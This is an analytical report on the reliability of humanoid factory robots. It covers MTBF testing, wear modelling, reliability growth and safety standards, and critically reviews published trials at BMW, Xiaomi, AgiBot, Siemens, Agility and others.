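A robot that works for three hours and then charges for one is available at most 75% of the time, so a plant needs four robots to keep three stations occupied. If the robot can swap its battery in three minutes instead, it loses less than 2% of its time. The plant then has to buy extra batteries and chargers, but that is probably cheaper than buying a third more robots. A wheeled robot that stays at one station may not need to run on its battery at all, because the plant can plug it in.

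Batteries also wear out. If a battery lasted 1,000 full charges, a robot working 16 hours a day on three-hour charges would wear it out in about 190 working days. The first sign is usually a shorter running time. A three-hour battery with 80% of its capacity left lasts 2 hours 24 minutes. Falls and vibration add other risks. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, notes that the danger depends on both the type of cell and how the battery fits into a moving machine.

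### What happens to the line

A robot that averages 200 hours between failures (MTBF) and takes four hours to repair is available 98% of the time (200/204). That may be good enough for a robot that packs boxes on its own. But a line that needs ten such robots working in series runs only about 82% of the time (0.98^10). The table compares three ways to improve this, assuming independent failures and enough technicians.

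| Ten robots in series | Share of time the line can run |
|---|---|
| MTBF of 200 hours, four-hour repair | 82% |
| The same, with one spare robot that can immediately replace any of the ten | 98% |
| MTBF of 200 hours, failed part replaced in 15 minutes | 99% |
| MTBF of 2,000 hours, four-hour repair | 98% |

One spare robot or fast repairs can therefore help a plant about as much as making its robots ten times as reliable. General-purpose robots have an advantage here, since one spare humanoid could fill in at many stations, while a spare welding cell can only weld. But the spare would need the right gripper and training, and would have to start within the takt time.

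Fast repairs depend on design. *Humanoid Factors* recommends hands and sensor heads that a user can replace on site, so nobody has to ship the whole robot away. A technician can then repair the broken hand on a bench while the robot works with another. Using the same motor and gearbox in many joints also helps, because the robot would need fewer kinds of spare part. *Demonstrating Mobile Manipulation in the Wild* (2024), which tested a robot in a grocery store, found that a machine with one type of actuator throughout was also more reliable than the team's earlier mixed designs. But a 15-minute swap has to include calibration, or the new hand may put every housing in slightly the wrong place.

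Storing parts between stations can keep the line running during short stops. At one housing a minute, 30 stored housings keep the next station busy for half an hour, which covers most of the stops in Sickler's data. Covering a four-hour repair would take 240. After a repair, the station has to work faster than the rest of the line to refill the storage. If it can run 10% faster, it takes five hours to replace 30 housings, and another failure during that time may stop the line.

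The cost of a stop varies too much, from a jammed feeder to a broken press, for one figure to be useful. Formic, a robot supplier, repeats a second-hand estimate of up to $260,000 per equipment failure in general manufacturing, with higher costs in the car industry. A plant manager estimating the cost of a stop would start from the line's own output.

If the plant lost $25 for every housing it failed to make, it would lose $1,500 for each hour the line was down. Over 4,000 scheduled hours a year, the line with 82% availability would be down for about 720 hours and lose about $1.1 million. With 15-minute swaps, it would lose about $75,000. These figures are invented, and the plant could make up some of the lost output with overtime.

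## How long it takes to improve and prove reliability

A maker can show within weeks that its robots rarely fail at random, if it runs many at once. Finding out when their parts wear out takes months or years, and making the robots ten times as reliable would probably take several years. AI could speed up fault-finding and software changes a lot, but endurance tests much less.

### A test without failures

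The simplest way to prove a mean time between failures (MTBF) is to run robots for a set number of hours and allow no failures. If failures are equally likely at any time, the chance of running T hours without one is e^(−T/MTBF). A robot with an MTBF of 10,000 hours would run 30,000 hours without a failure 5% of the time, and a less reliable robot would do so less often. A maker that sees no failures in 30,000 hours can therefore claim an MTBF of at least 10,000 hours with 95% confidence. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from NIST, the US measurement agency, also gives a test length of three times the MTBF.

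One robot would need almost three and a half years of non-stop work to complete the test. But the maker can add up the hours of several robots, so 100 robots could finish in 300 hours each, or 12.5 days.

A similar formula works for success rates. To show a success rate R with confidence C, a robot needs n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) successes in a row (Jose, 2023). For a 99.9% success rate at 95% confidence, n is 2,995. A robot with a 60-second cycle could do that in just over six shifts, but it would need about 62 shifts to show 99.99%. Even if Physical Intelligence's robot made no mistakes with its 59 chocolate boxes, that run would only show a 95% success rate at the same confidence.

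Surgeons have the same problem when they haven't yet seen a certain complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule of thumb that after n operations without the complication, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n.

A test that allows no failures will also often fail good robots. A robot with an MTBF of 30,000 hours, three times the requirement, would pass the 30,000-hour test only 37% of the time. According to NIST's table, a test that allows up to ten failures must last about 17 times the required MTBF. That would take the 100 robots 71 days, but the same robot would then pass 97% of the time.

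### How worn parts can pass the test

No robot in the 12.5-day test runs for more than 300 hours. If every robot contains a gear that wears out at around 5,000 hours, the test ends long before those gears fail. Reliability Analytics' *MTBF Test Time Calculator* explains that testing more robots for fewer hours each only works if the failure rate is constant and nothing wears out.

Engineers often describe wear with the Weibull distribution, in which the share of parts that have failed by time t is:

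share failed = 1 − e^(−(t/η)^β)

Here η is the age by which 63% of the parts have failed, and β is the shape parameter. If β is below 1, the failure rate falls with age, for example because badly assembled parts fail early. If β equals 1, the rate is constant, and if β is above 1, it rises as the parts wear. NIST gives the example of a car's fuel pump with a β of 1.5 and an η of 8,000 hours. If drivers used the pumps for 800 hours a year, about 30% would fail within five years.

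For a robot gear with an η of 5,000 hours and an assumed β of 3, the chance of failure within 300 hours is about 0.02%. If each of the 100 robots had one such gear, all the gears would survive the test about 98% of the time. But about 63 of them would fail by 5,000 hours, which is a little over ten months at 16 hours a day.

To find this out directly, the maker has to run some gears until they are old. By Jose's formula, if 29 gears run for 5,000 hours without a failure, the maker can be 95% confident that at least 90% of its gears will last that long. The test takes seven months, and adding more gears wouldn't shorten it. If the maker doesn't know β, it also needs to see some gears fail. NIST considers ten failures usually enough for a reasonable estimate, while estimates from fewer than five are often very inaccurate.

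### Making parts age faster

Few companies can wait that long, so engineers use accelerated life testing, which makes parts age faster. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. At 16 loads a day, its median life would be about ten months.

Testing around the clock works well for washing machines because they are idle most of the time, but factory robots aren't. Agility Robotics wants the next version of its humanoid robot, Digit, to work more than 20 hours a day (Ticong, 2026, *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*). Testing such a robot around the clock would age it at most 20% faster than normal use.

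Engineers can also increase the load. Under the cube rule for strain-wave gears, a gear that lasts 5,000 hours at normal torque would last about 1,500 hours at 1.5 times that torque and 625 hours, or less than a month, at twice the torque. But the extra torque might crack the gear's flexible cup, a failure that might never happen in normal use, and the grease might age no faster than before.

NIST therefore warns against using stress levels in accelerated tests that are so high they cause new kinds of failure, and advises planning for one kind of failure at a time. A robot maker would need separate tests for gears, cables, batteries and finger tendons, and these wouldn't cover how the parts affect each other. Accelerating a test of the whole robot isn't a good solution because higher torque, heat and vibration speed up different kinds of wear by different amounts. Meeker lists accelerated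 tests of whole systems among the common pitfalls.

Engineers use another method, the highly accelerated life test (HALT), to find and fix a product's weak points. They shake, heat and cool the product well beyond normal conditions until something breaks. Escobar and Meeker consider it very risky to predict a product's life from such a test. They also mention a company that spent a lot of money removing a fault that would never have occurred in normal use.

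Measuring wear before anything fails may be a better way to save time. If a gear becomes useless at 0.1 degrees of looseness and has reached 0.02 degrees after 1,000 hours, it might last about 5,000 hours. This assumes wear continues at the same rate, so the maker should still run a few gears until they fail.

### How reliability grows

Proving reliability is only useful once the robot is reliable, and new machines usually aren't. Engineers improve them by running them, finding out why they fail, and changing the design. The resulting increase in MTBF is called reliability growth.

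In the early 1960s, J. T. Duane of General Electric noticed a pattern in failure data for aircraft generators, a jet engine and other machines. The cumulative MTBF, which is all the operating hours so far divided by all the failures so far, rose as a power of the hours:

cumulative MTBF = K × T^α

T is the total number of operating hours, K is a constant and α is the growth exponent. NIST's *Duane plots* gives an example in which a machine failed eight times in 1,500 hours. The first failure came after 33 hours, but by the eighth the cumulative MTBF had reached 187 hours. The growth exponent α was 0.437. The current MTBF was higher, about 333 hours, because the cumulative figure included the early failures.

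Each round of improving reliability takes more hours of operation than the last because the most frequent faults appear first. In 10,000 hours, a fault that occurs every 100 hours will appear about 100 times, while one that occurs every 10,000 hours may appear once or not at all.

Engineers mostly agree on the range of the exponent. NIST says it is between 0.3 and 0.6 in virtually all improvement tests. SARS's *Reliability Growth Models*, a chapter of a British defence manual, uses 0.1 for projects that pay little attention to reliability and 0.6 for vigorous test programmes in which faults are fixed quickly. It recommends 0.4 for planning when a project has proper reliability testing and no more specific information is available.

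With an exponent of 0.4, raising the MTBF tenfold takes 10^(1/0.4), or about 316, times as many total hours. If a robot fleet's total hours grow 3.5-fold a year, that takes ln(316) / ln(3.5), or about 4.6, years. The table shows how the number of years changes with the exponent and with how fast the hours grow.

| Growth exponent | Hours needed for a tenfold gain | Years if hours double each year | Years if hours grow 3.5-fold | Years if hours grow tenfold |
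|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2,154 times the start | 11.1 | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.4 | 316 times | 8.3 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 6.6 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 46 times | 5.5 | 3.1 | 1.7 |

A tenfold improvement may not be enough. Going from the Shanghai draft's target of 1,000 hours to 40,000 hours, the low end of what makers claim for industrial arms, would mean a 40-fold rise in a humanoid's MTBF. That would take about 10,000 times as many hours of operation, or 7.4 years if those hours grew 3.5-fold a year. But many plants could manage with a lower MTBF if they had spare robots and fast repairs.

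The calculation also depends on continued sales. Multiplying Digit's 65,000 operating hours by 316 gives about 20 million hours, which around 4,000 robots could work in a year at 5,000 hours each. If a fleet stayed the same size after its first year, it would need another 315 years to collect 316 times the hours. Makers therefore need to sell robots to make them reliable, but many customers will want that reliability before they buy.

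### Why a fleet may not follow the curve

Operating hours improve a robot only if someone investigates the failures and changes the design. Duane's pattern comes from programmes in which engineers did this promptly. After a wrist breaks at a customer's plant, a humanoid maker may design a stronger one but fit it only to new robots. The older robots would then keep failing in the same way, and their hours would add much less to reliability growth.

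Reliability also depends on operating conditions. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth Models* (2015), a chapter of a report on US defence equipment, notes that laboratory tests can give a much higher mean time between failures than later field tests. A robot could likewise improve for a year in clean warehouses and then fail more often in a machine shop full of oil and metal chips.

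Jones (2022) argues in *A Misperception in Reliability Growth Modelling*, a NASA conference paper, that reliability growth usually stops once the failure rate is low enough, leaving a constant rate of failures from faults that are rare or that nobody can fix. For a humanoid, these might include damage from falls. Extending the growth curve to 40,000 hours is therefore much more doubtful than extending it to a few thousand.

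According to the British manual, a major redesign partly creates a new machine, so engineers have to start a new curve from whatever MTBF the redesigned machine has. A new hand, for example, brings new faults, and the maker can't assume that thousands of hours with the old hand apply to it. If the redesign halved the robot's MTBF, regaining the lost reliability at an exponent of 0.4 would take 5.7 times as many hours, or about 1.4 years if hours grow 3.5-fold a year.

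But a redesign can also raise the MTBF in one step, for example by replacing a poor gearbox with a proven one. Young products often have several such easy improvements left, so for a few years humanoids could improve faster than the table suggests. They could also improve more slowly if makers keep changing the hardware to add abilities.

### What Agility does, and what AI could speed up

Bogle and Corpuz (2026), two infrastructure engineers at Agility, described part of the company's reliability work in a public talk, *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems*. They prioritize repairing failures quickly over preventing them. Their approach is to set a target for the share of time robots must be available, detect faults sooner, group related alerts, page an engineer automatically, and shorten repairs.

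This makes sense because MTBF grows slowly. Halving the repair time raises availability as much as doubling the MTBF, which takes 5.7 times the operating hours at an exponent of 0.4. Halving the repair time might take only better alerts and a stock of spare parts. But faster repairs don't reduce the number of falls or dropped loads.

Bogle and Corpuz treat the network as a separate source of failures because robots lose their Wi-Fi connection as they move around. If a robot moves a container but loses the connection before reporting it, the system may send the command again. Agility therefore designs its commands so that repeating one does no harm. Agility can also send new software, AI models and calibrations to robots remotely, so a fix for one robot can quickly reach the others.

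Less is known about Agility's hardware work. A job advert reposted by Zero G Talent, *Senior Staff Hardware Reliability Engineer*, lists HALT, vibration tests, temperature cycling and reliability growth modelling for parts including actuators, sensors and limbs. These are the standard methods, but the advert is only evidence of what Agility plans to do. Neither the advert nor the talk gives an MTBF or a failure count. In an interview for Tech Briefs' *From Simulation to Shop Floor*, Agility's Velagapudi says the company also tracks how Digit recovers from problems such as broken containers and slippery floors, and how often people must intervene. Agility uses the results to change the hardware and the control software.

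AI could help with this process by comparing motor currents across a fleet to find the pattern that comes before a gear fails. It could also read repair reports, suggest causes and draft the design of a new bracket. Simulation already helps with control software. NVIDIA, which sells computers for running simulations, says Agility can now develop and test new controllers in days instead of weeks.

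How much repair time AI saves depends on the fault. A cracked wrist bracket might need two weeks of diagnosis, two weeks of redesign, four weeks for a supplier to make the new part and four weeks of endurance testing. If AI reduced diagnosis and redesign to one day each, the repair would take a little over eight weeks instead of twelve. A software fault needs no new part or endurance testing, so the time to fix it could fall from weeks to days.

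In Duane's model, better diagnosis and quicker fixes would raise the exponent. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 cuts the wait for a tenfold gain in MTBF from 4.6 years to 3.1. Better design before the first test would raise the starting MTBF. If AI doubled it, the robots would need only a fivefold gain to reach the same target, which takes 3.2 years at an exponent of 0.4. AI could plausibly do both, but nobody seems to have published a growth curve showing that it has.

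Running a gear non-stop for 5,000 hours at normal load takes about seven months, and AI can't shorten that. Three rounds of redesign and testing would take almost two years. Overloading the gear or measuring its wear early could shorten the tests, and AI might improve the predictions of gear life based on them, but the maker still has to check those predictions against gears that have run for the full time. Changing a supplier also takes time, because the new company has to make tooling and samples and the robot maker has to repeat some of its tests.

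### Approval for robots that balance

A reliable robot also has to be safe around people. A fixed arm can cut its power in an emergency, but a standing humanoid that does so may fall on someone. It has to keep its motors running until it is stable, for example by stopping and lowering itself to the floor before switching off.

The humanoid that stopped within 1.3 seconds of losing communications shows that a controlled stop is possible. But a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 2 metres in that time, so the robot would have to detect them from more than 2 metres away.

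It is hard to prove by testing alone that such a stop is dependable enough. To show with 95% confidence that it has a dangerous failure less than once in a million hours, a maker would need 3 million hours of operation without one, equivalent to about 340 robots running non-stop for a year. Safety engineers therefore rely heavily on analysing the design and duplicating critical parts. This is much easier if conventional software handles the stop than if a learned controller does.

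The main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, doesn't cover balance. The new edition of its first part, ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025), published in February 2025, treats the robot as an incomplete machine, and the second part covers integrating it into a workplace. According to a proposal on the website of BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobile robots. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and a standard for mobile service robots doesn't apply to factories.

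ISO is writing a new standard, ISO 25785-1, to fill this gap. It covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs or wheels. It was a working draft in June 2025, and a year later ISO listed it as a committee draft under review. A later draft still has to go to a wider vote, so publication seems more likely in 2027 or 2028 than in 2026. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project begun in March 2026 to adopt it as a European standard.

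Even then, the standard won't cover robots that handle dangerous loads such as molten metal, which rules out some foundry jobs. ISO plans to cover how to integrate balancing robots into a workplace in a separate second part, which may matter as much to a plant manager as the first.

Companies don't have to wait for the standard, but without it they must make more of the safety case themselves. *Agility Robotics Opens 60K Sq Ft Training Facility Near Tesla Optimus* (2026) reports that Digit v5, planned for autumn 2026, will sense people and no longer need a zone reserved for robots. Until customers and regulators accept robots working without such a zone, plants can keep humanoids in areas without people, where a fall may break the robot but won't injure a worker. There, the robots can still accumulate the operating hours their makers need to improve them.

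## What humanoid robots have done in factories so far

Humanoid robots have done production work in several factories, nearly all of it moving objects from one place to another. In 2025 and 2026 they loaded welding fixtures, fed testing machines and carried containers, with reported success rates between 90% and 99.99%. In the two cases with a published speed comparison, they worked at half a person's pace or less. Almost all the numbers come from the robots' makers or their customers, and no outside organization appears to have measured any of the trials.

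### Keeping pace with a car line

The longest documented run on a car line took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. A humanoid called Figure 02 took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a welding fixture, where ordinary six-axis arms welded them. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the robot ran for more than 1,250 hours, loaded over 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 X3 cars. At ten hours a day, five days a week, 1,250 hours is about 25 weeks.

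Figure required the robot to place parts to within 5 mm in 2 seconds. It set a cycle time of 84 seconds, of which loading could take 37. It also wanted all three parts placed correctly in more than 99% of cycles, and no interventions during a shift. Figure published these targets but not how often the robot met them.

Its other numbers give a rough estimate of the robot's speed. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts take 30,000 cycles, which would last 700 hours at 84 seconds each. Over 1,250 hours, the average is 150 seconds per cycle. The robot may have spent the extra time waiting for the line, or it may have been slow in the early months.

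Figure disclosed which part broke most often, which few makers do. It was the forearm, where motors for three wrist movements share a tight space that is hard to cool. A circuit board there passed signals from the main computer to the wrist. For the next model, Figure 03, the company removed that board and the cables that moved with the wrist, and connected the wrist's motor controllers directly to the computer. Redesigns like this are how reliability is supposed to improve, but Figure doesn't say how many hardware failures there were, only that they were minimal.

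BMW's press release, *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* (Torka), confirms the number of cars but gives no success rate either. The operation also started small. Fortune (2025) reported in April 2025 that, according to a BMW spokesperson, a single robot was doing one limited job and had practised outside production hours until March. Two months before that report, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, had spoken of a "fleet" of humanoids at work for BMW.

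Figure returned to Spartanburg in 2026 with Figure 03 and a harder job called sequencing. Parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot has to put them into a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. The parts may have shifted or cover one another, so the robot can't repeat one fixed movement. It also pulls a heavy cart. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* describes the work as a first demonstration and gives no hours, cycles or success rate.

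Unlike Figure, Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, has published its robot's success rate. In March 2026 it tested a humanoid on fitting self-tapping nuts, which cut their own thread. According to ChinaEVHome's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robot Hits 90.2% Success Rate in Auto Factory Pilot* (2026), the robot ran for three hours, met the takt time of 76 seconds and fitted the nuts on both sides correctly 90.2% of the time. Three hours at that pace is about 142 cycles, so around 14 failed, or about one every 13 minutes.

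TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* reports that Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, said the biggest challenge was keeping up with the line. Four months later, the success rate had reached 98%, which TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) puts one percentage point below human workers. The robot therefore failed about twice as often as they did. Over an eight-hour shift at 76 seconds per cycle, that would be about eight failures instead of four.

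It isn't clear whether the robot still worked at that pace, because Xiaomi gave no cycle time, uptime, level of autonomy or number of parts for the newer result, as Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* notes. Still, cutting the failure rate from nearly 10% to 2% in four months is fast progress if the conditions were similar. Xiaomi also gave the robot two new jobs, sorting flexible side panels for the centre console and folding empty parts bins, and reported a 90% success rate for each.

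Xiaomi's robot combines a VLA with a second model that adjusts the robot's grip using data from touch sensors, the kind of data Brooks favours. Xiaomi hasn't shown how much the touch sensors help.

### A tablet factory on a livestream

AgiBot, a Shanghai start-up, claims the highest success rate of any humanoid maker with a published factory trial. Its G2 robots work in Nanchang for Longcheer, a contract manufacturer of phones and tablets. They pick tablets from a conveyor, place them in testing machines and sort them afterwards.

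In its April release, AgiBot (2026) reported a success rate of over 99% across 140 hours of operation, with downtime losses below 4% and each operation taking 19 to 20 seconds. A copy distributed by AAP, the Australian news agency, gives the success rate as "over 99.9%". At the stated output of about 3,000 tablets per shift, a 99% success rate would mean 30 failures per shift, and 99.9% would mean three.

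CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) describes one run of 2,283 tasks without an error. By the rule of 3/n, this shows a failure rate below about 0.13%, which is not quite low enough to support a claim of 99.9% reliability. The task count seems inconsistent with the stated pace of 19 to 20 seconds per task, since 2,283 tasks in eight hours is one every 12.6 seconds. AgiBot may have added up several robots' work, or counted picking up and putting down as separate tasks.

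In June, AgiBot broadcast its robots live from the factory for six days. AgiBot (2026) reported that they completed 64,828 tasks in 64 hours of operation with a success rate of 99.99%, while the line produced 17,625 tablets. There were eight robots, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), so each completed a task every 28 seconds on average, including any waiting. The working day ran from 8 a.m. to 7 p.m., according to Zhang (2026) in *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes*, a report for the news service Yicai. The Shanghai page calls the test "24/7", but that would have taken 144 hours.

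Zhang also describes a failure in which one robot lost its connection to a testing machine, two tablets ended up stacked together, and a person had to step in. The robot reported the fault, moved to another station and was working again about two minutes later. Two bad tablets out of 17,625 is a success rate that rounds to the 99.99% AgiBot claims, so the company may have counted failures per tablet. If it counted them per task, about six tasks failed.

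A live broadcast is better evidence than an edited video, because the company can't leave out the bad attempts. This one is probably the best public evidence that a general-purpose robot can be dependable at one station. The job suited the robots, since tablets are rigid and nearly identical. By the end of the broadcast, engineers from both companies had spent about six months on the installation and fixed about 60 problems, including misread sensors that caused collisions and commands that got lost between machines.

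This history makes AgiBot's claim that it integrated the robots into the production line within 36 hours, without custom tooling, less impressive. Li Long, who runs Longcheer's robotics business, says in the same release that it took four months to get the G2 into mass production. The 36 hours must leave out most of the preparation, which would need to shrink for a robot to move easily between jobs.

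In June, Li said "the key problem we still need to solve" was getting robots to match the pace of human workers while staying very reliable. According to Zhang, Li added that engineers still have to train the robots for every new application. AgiBot planned to have 100 robots in this deployment by the third quarter of 2026, but nobody appears to have published a count showing that it did.

### Bearings and containers

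The clearest comparison with a human worker comes from ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel-hub bearings. Humanoids made by Leju load and unload parts there. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, a commentary by a writer at a Chinese market-analysis service, reports a success rate above 98% over more than 60,000 parts. Each loading cycle takes a robot 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker and as little as 10 for a fixed arm.

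After a year, about a dozen robots had worked around 1,000 hours and loaded 60,000 parts. The hours must be their combined total, because at 1,000 hours each, a robot would have loaded only one part every 12 minutes. Each robot therefore averaged about 83 hours, or roughly ten eight-hour shifts. One skilled worker could have loaded all the parts in 250 hours, a little over six working weeks.

City News Service also reports that the robots' mean time between failures (MTBF) meets the required standard, but gives neither the MTBF nor the standard. If a fleet had run for a total of 1,000 hours without a failure, that would show only that its MTBF was at least about 333 hours, at 95% confidence. The trial has therefore produced useful information about gripping and speed, but very little about wear.

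The robots needed about 15,000 practice grasps to learn to grip reliably. They could succeed more than 95% of the time in the laboratory, but in the workshop, oil on the floor, changing light and people walking past caused new errors. The installation later grew to 15 robots at 15 workstations, handling more than ten types of part.

At Siemens' electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, a robot from the British company Humanoid moved plastic containers, called totes, from a stack to a conveyor. The robot has a humanlike upper body and arms but rolls on wheels. Humanoid (2026) reports that it moved 60 totes an hour with a success rate above 90% during a two-week trial. Siemens, the customer, has published the same numbers.

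Press coverage may have made the trial sound more demanding than it was. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens’ Erlangen plant* (2026) describes over eight hours of autonomous work. Humanoid's own account separately lists more than eight hours of uptime and more than 30 minutes of continuous autonomous operation. A robot can be switched on and in working order for eight hours even if people help it several times. The company also gives separate success rates for all picks and for autonomous ones, which suggests people helped with some.

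Agility's Digit has by far the longest record of any humanoid, with the 65,000 operating hours mentioned earlier. Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI* attributes those hours to nine customer facilities. They were spread over nearly three years, so they equal about 11 robots each working 2,000 hours a year, which is very little for a factory machine.

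Customers for Agility Robotics' humanoid robot Digit include Toyota's Canadian plants and the car-parts maker Schaeffler, but the best-documented site is a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO, where Digit lifts totes from mobile robots and puts them on conveyors. Agility's *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* reports more than 100,000 totes at about 98% accuracy "while on-task". If accuracy means the share of totes handled correctly, Digit mishandled about 2,000 of them. The figure also excludes any time when the robot was charging, broken or waiting for help.

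The current Digit runs for two hours for every hour of charging, so it can work at most 16 hours a day. It has worked in cells that keep people away from it, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) explains. Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026. It should run for 90 minutes on a nine-minute charge and work near people, but the first customers won't get it before 2027.

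### Walker S2 and Optimus

UBTech is a Shenzhen company that works with the carmaker BYD and the electronics manufacturer Foxconn. Its chief brand officer, Michael Tam, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the Walker S2 humanoid was 30 to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and quality control (*Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer*, The Irish Times, 2026). UBTech hoped to reach 80% by 2027.

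Measuring a robot's output as a percentage of a human worker's is more useful to a plant manager than a success rate, because it should account for slowness and lost time as well as mistakes. But UBTech hasn't published the hours, tasks and stoppages behind its percentage. The Walker S2 can change its own battery, but a person had to change its hands for different tasks. UBTech hoped to develop a multifunctional hand that year.

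Tesla has set much larger targets for its humanoid, Optimus, but the robot has done much less factory work. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in March 2025 that the company aimed to build about 5,000 of them that year. In October he told investors that the hand and forearm accounted for most of the engineering difficulty. In January 2026 he said that Optimus was still in research and development, and that Tesla's factories were not using it in any material way.

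Tesla's long-term target is up to a million robots a year, according to Supercar Blondie's *China’s new factory is producing one humanoid robot every 30 minutes*. Tesla doesn't appear to have published operating hours, a success rate or a count of parts for any factory job, so the target is evidence of little beyond its ambitions. The trouble with hands is easier to believe, because the forearm was the part that broke most often on Figure's robots and UBTech's robots needed a person to change their hands.

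### The trials compared

The table gives the same details for each trial. "Not published" means the company doesn't appear to have released the number. The companies defined success in different ways, so a higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean a better robot.

| Robot and site | Task | Hours and output | Success rate | Speed | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, BMW | Loading a welding fixture | 1,250+ hours, 90,000+ parts | Target above 99%, result not published | Target 84 seconds per cycle | Target zero, result not published |
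| Xiaomi, March 2026 | Fitting nuts | 3 hours | 90.2% | 76 seconds per cycle | Not published |
| Xiaomi, July 2026 | Same | Not published | 98% | Not published | Not published |
| AgiBot G2, Longcheer, April 2026 | Loading tablet testers | 140+ hours | Over 99% | 19–20 seconds per operation | "Minimal" |
| AgiBot G2, Longcheer, June 2026 | Same, with sorting | 64 hours, 64,828 tasks | 99.99% | About 28 seconds per task and robot (calculated) | One reported case |
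| Leju Kuavo, ZhaoFeng | Loading bearing parts | About 1,000 hours, 60,000+ parts | Above 98% | 35–40 seconds; a person takes 15 | Not published |
| Humanoid HMND 01, Siemens | Moving totes | Two weeks, 8+ hours' uptime | Above 90% | 60 totes an hour | Not published |
| Agility Digit, GXO | Moving totes | 100,000+ totes | About 98% on-task | Not published | Not published |
| UBTech Walker S2, various | Stacking boxes, quality control | Not published | Not published | 30–50% of a worker's output | A person changes the hands |

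The missing answers are mostly in the last column, so it's hard to tell how many failures the robots fixed themselves. AgiBot is the only one of these companies with a publicly described intervention, which is known because the robot was on a livestream.

The trials are good evidence that humanoids can handle rigid objects in a working factory. Humanoids with different hardware did so on different continents, with success rates far above those of the robots that tidied unfamiliar homes. The factories made the work easier by giving them one station, known parts and months of adjustment. It is still unclear whether humanoids can do this work for less money than a worker or a fixed arm, because none of these companies has published the full cost, including the engineers who set up and looked after the robots.

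### What loading leaves untested

Most of the jobs end when the robot places an object in a welding fixture, in a testing machine or on a conveyor, which handles the next step. If the robot puts a tote down crooked, a camera can detect the mistake and someone can straighten the tote. Assembly mistakes can be harder to detect. If a worker pinches a rubber seal inside a gearbox housing, for example, the mistake may go unnoticed until the leak test, or until a customer's car leaks oil.

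Assembly also requires precise positioning and control over force. The BMW job allowed 5 mm of error, and the tablet job about 1 mm. A bearing seat in the housing allows only a few hundredths of a millimetre, which a robot can achieve only by using force feedback to guide the part in or by relying on a fixture. AgiBot's robots also work on a battery line at a joint venture of SAIC and General Motors, where Zhang reports a positioning accuracy of 0.1 mm. But a robot can reach the right position and still bend a pin or tear a gasket. AgiBot hasn't given a success rate for that line.

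Xiaomi's trial with nuts is the closest to real assembly. TechNode describes the job as a loading station, while ChinaEVHome says the robot installs the nuts, so a separate machine may do the tightening. None of these trials includes routing a cable, plugging in connectors inside a car or finding out why two parts won't fit. City News Service expects humanoids to need at least eight more years for wiring harnesses, welding, painting and polishing. This is one commentator's estimate, and Xiaomi's progress in four months is another reason not to treat it as firm.

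The trials have also barely tested how easily a plant can give the same robot another job. ZhaoFeng fitted one robot to each of 15 workstations. Digit has largely moved totes since its first commercial deployment. Figure took on a second job at BMW, but used a new robot model and new control software for it. In a more convincing test, a plant would move a robot from the bearing line to another task by the next day, then publish how many hours the engineers spent on the change and how often the robot failed over the following month.

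### How many robots, and where they went

China's humanoid shipments came to about 18,000 in 2025, and City News Service reports an expected 62,500 for 2026. Two of the three worldwide counts for 2025 are lower than the count for China alone. The research firm Omdia estimated about 13,000 shipments worldwide, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026). *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans* (Ngo, 2026) cites 16,000 installations from Counterpoint Research, and Interact Analysis counted over 20,000 produced.

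A national total can't be larger than the world's, so these firms must be counting different things. AgiBot's range includes full-size robots, smaller ones and robots on wheels, and a count that leaves out one of these groups will be much lower. Counts of production, shipments and installations also differ when robots sit in a warehouse or move between a maker and its own training centre.

Only a small share of these robots do factory work. Marco Wang of Interact Analysis told the Financial Times that most humanoid deployments in China were in government-sponsored research centres, which fits the International Federation of Robotics' finding that many buyers wanted robots for research or training data. If the 10% share that Interact Analysis found for real-world applications in 2025 also held for the 62,500, about 6,250 would be put to real use, some of them outside factories. This is only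 a rough estimate, since the share could easily change in a year.

AgiBot has the same gap. It delivered 5,000 robots in less than three months between March and June 2026, but expected to deliver only a little over 1,000 to chip plants, car-parts makers, warehouses and commercial services by the end of the year. UBTech met its target of delivering 500 factory humanoids in 2025 and wanted to make 10,000 by the end of 2026. At the time of the interview, its revenue still came mainly from consumer and educational robots.

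### Why factories order slow robots

Manufacturers are buying humanoids partly because they fear falling behind. Tam said they were racing to order robots because a rival such as Tesla might gain an advantage from its own. Chinese policymakers have also encouraged factories to use them. Purchases made for these reasons show that managers expect humanoids to become useful, but they are weaker evidence of usefulness than measured savings would be.

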